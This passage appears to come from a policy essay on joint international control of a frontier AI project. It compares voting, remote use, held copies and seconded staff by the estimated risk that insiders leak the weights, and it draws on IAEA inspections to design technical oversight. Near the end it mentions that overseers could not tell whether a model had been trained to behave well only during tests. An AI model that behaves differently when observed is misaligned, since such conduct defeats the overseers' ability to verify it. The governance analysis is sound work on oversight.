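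In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a specialist guesses that most leading developers have just finished RAND's second security level and are moving into the third, with perhaps a few starting on the fourth. He stresses that nobody states this publicly. Work on the top level has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security (2026)* draws on American government rules for rooms that hold the most secret papers and for blocking the stray signals that computers give off. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that securing buildings and hardware suppliers would take years.

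This gap is a reason to involve governments. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project (2025)* cites RAND's doubt that private companies can stop determined states by themselves. A joint project might get help from several governments, but it would also admit some of the states that the developers' standards leave out.

### Three ways to share control

Proposals for joint control differ over whether members should vote, use the model, or hold it. In this hypothetical example, twenty states share a project that one of them hosts. Every site that holds the weights follows RAND's benchmark by letting only 20 people copy them, and those people all leak at the Los Alamos rate. The third design has two versions, one in which members hold copies and one in which they send staff to the laboratory.

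| Design | What members gain | Their people with access | Ten-year chance that an insider leaks the weights | Closest past episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members vote | Decision rights | 100 | 6% | The committee that supervised Urenco |
| Members use the model remotely | Use | 2,000 | 6% | Project Glasswing |
| Members hold copies | Possession | 400 | 69% | LLaMA |
| Members staff the laboratory | Knowledge | 200 | 6% | The British Mission at Los Alamos |

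The 6% in three of the rows comes from the host's own 20 people, so it would be the same with five members or fifty. The risk of break-ins also wouldn't grow with membership, since hackers would have one site to break into in these three designs, compared with twenty if members held copies.

**Members vote.** Five people from each state would see test results and attend meetings, and they could leak the results and what they heard in the meetings. Urenco's supervisory committee had a similar role, and Khan got his designs from a subcontractor, not from the committee. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* uses another precedent, Intelsat, which ran the global satellite network. Its member states voted in proportion to their use of the system, and COMSAT, a private American company, managed it for 15 years.

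Intelsat does not quite fit this design, however, because it shared all its technical information with its members. A reply in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* concedes this, and suggests that an AI project could share only some information and require strong security from its contractors. It adds that members would have less reason to build their own advanced AI and perhaps publish it. If so, admitting a state could slow diffusion even if it added a few leaks. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* moves further from sharing technology by having investors in many countries own shares in the companies that develop AI.

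Under Forethought's proposed treaty, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding states. Votes matter little if the host can ignore them, but the leaders of all nine states would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centers. A switch would give a member power over the model without a copy of it, though a mistaken or hostile member could misuse the switch.

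**Members use the model remotely.** If 20 states each had 100 analysts using the model, and analysts leaked logins at the 0.8% a year estimated from the LLaMA leak, about 16 logins would leak each year. Each would work until the host noticed. Forethought proposes offering cheap, restricted use even to countries outside the project, and withdrawing it from any that attacked a member or trained a large model without permission. Access can serve as this kind of reward only if the host can revoke it. Members might therefore find it too weak a guarantee, since the host could also cut them off in a dispute over something else.

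If members hold the weights, full copies at twenty sites are hard to defend even when every site is well run. Two-person approval won't stop a government that sends in its police, and RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organizations on their own soil.

Forethought suggests encrypting the weights, if that proves technically feasible, and giving each of the nine founders a part. Unlocking the file would take six of the nine parts. If each state has a 1% chance a year of losing what it holds, nine full copies have a 60% chance of at least one loss in ten years. If the losses are independent, the chance that thieves get six of the nine parts in that time is about one in 20,000. The losses might not be independent, since several states could use the same faulty software. The weights must also be unlocked somewhere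 for the model to run, and a thief would target that place instead.

Sealed hardware might allow members to run the model at home without being able to read its weights. *AI Security Priorities* proposes such devices partly so that governments could use models in highly sensitive places. RAND describes a version that would store the weights and answer requests but have no way to output them. Members could then use the model much as they would remotely, without depending on the host's servers. In 2024, RAND's specialists considered the underlying technology promising but not ready.

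**Members staff the laboratory.** Ten researchers from each state would learn how to train the next model, even without access to the weights. If 200 people leaked at the Los Alamos rate, there would be a 44% chance of at least one leak in ten years. Much of what they learned would also spread lawfully, as knowledge did when the British Mission went home. A state that wants the ability to build advanced AI should therefore prefer this version, while one that only wants a say in how it is used has little need for it.

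### Overseers who know enough

The most serious objection to the voting design is that delegates can't provide oversight if they don't know enough about what they're voting on. A delegate who sees only the host's summary of a safety test can't tell whether the test was any good. Oversight requires someone to run the model, question the engineers, and check that the weights are secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* suggests keeping weights at a few sites whose security another party can verify. But whoever verifies a site's security learns how it works, and RAND's fourth security level treats those details as secret.

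For decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have visited plants whose designs could help a state make a bomb. The agency's safeguards rules, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), forbid staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information to anyone but the Director General and colleagues he has authorized. To limit what inspectors could disclose, the agency and the states with centrifuges agreed in the early 1980s that inspectors would do most of their measuring outside the centrifuge halls and enter them only a limited number of times a year. Inspectors can check how much uranium goes in and comes out, and how enriched it is, without learning how to build a centrifuge.

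The agency's record is mixed. News organizations routinely quote its confidential reports on Iran within hours of the agency sending them to member governments, so the leaks probably come from the states that vote on the findings. These reports contain quantities and accusations rather than designs. In 2012 hackers published experts' contact details taken from an old agency server. In September 2026 Iran claimed that breaches of confidentiality had exposed information later used to sabotage its nuclear sites, according to the state news agency's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). Iran has long been in dispute with the agency and gains from discrediting it, so its word alone does not establish the charge. The charge is still serious, because an inspector's notes on a building's layout can help someone attack it.

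The worst confirmed abuse involved a different body, UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that was searching Iraq for banned weapons. In January 1999 American officials told reporters that American spies had worked undercover on its teams. UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, which made it easy for those governments to place spies among them. The commission that replaced it employed its inspectors directly.

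Even a record with no leaks would prove little, because there are so few inspectors. An older IAEA brochure puts the number at just over 275, covering 190 states. At the Los Alamos rate, a group that size would average fewer than one leak over ten years and have a 45% chance of none.

The small number of inspectors is also the best reply to the objection. If 275 people can inspect 190 states, a joint AI project might need only about 30 technical overseers, who would report to the twenty governments without passing on details. At the Los Alamos rate, 30 people have an 8% chance of at least one leak in ten years. The risk may be higher, because the overseers would be among the people who knew most, and the few hundred such people in the wartime atomic project leaked at more than ten times the rate for Los Alamos as a whole. At that rate, the risk for 30 overseers is 63%.

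What the overseers see therefore matters at least as much. They could test the finished model, with its safeguards switched off, on the host's servers and measure how much computing power the project used, without learning the training methods. A second small group could inspect the vault without access to the model. This arrangement would leave some questions unanswered, such as whether the developers had trained the model to behave well only during tests, and overseers would need to see much more to settle them.

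A small team is also easier to weaken. States may refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. If the host of an AI project had the same right, it could remove ten of the 30 overseers and leave the other members with far less information when they voted.
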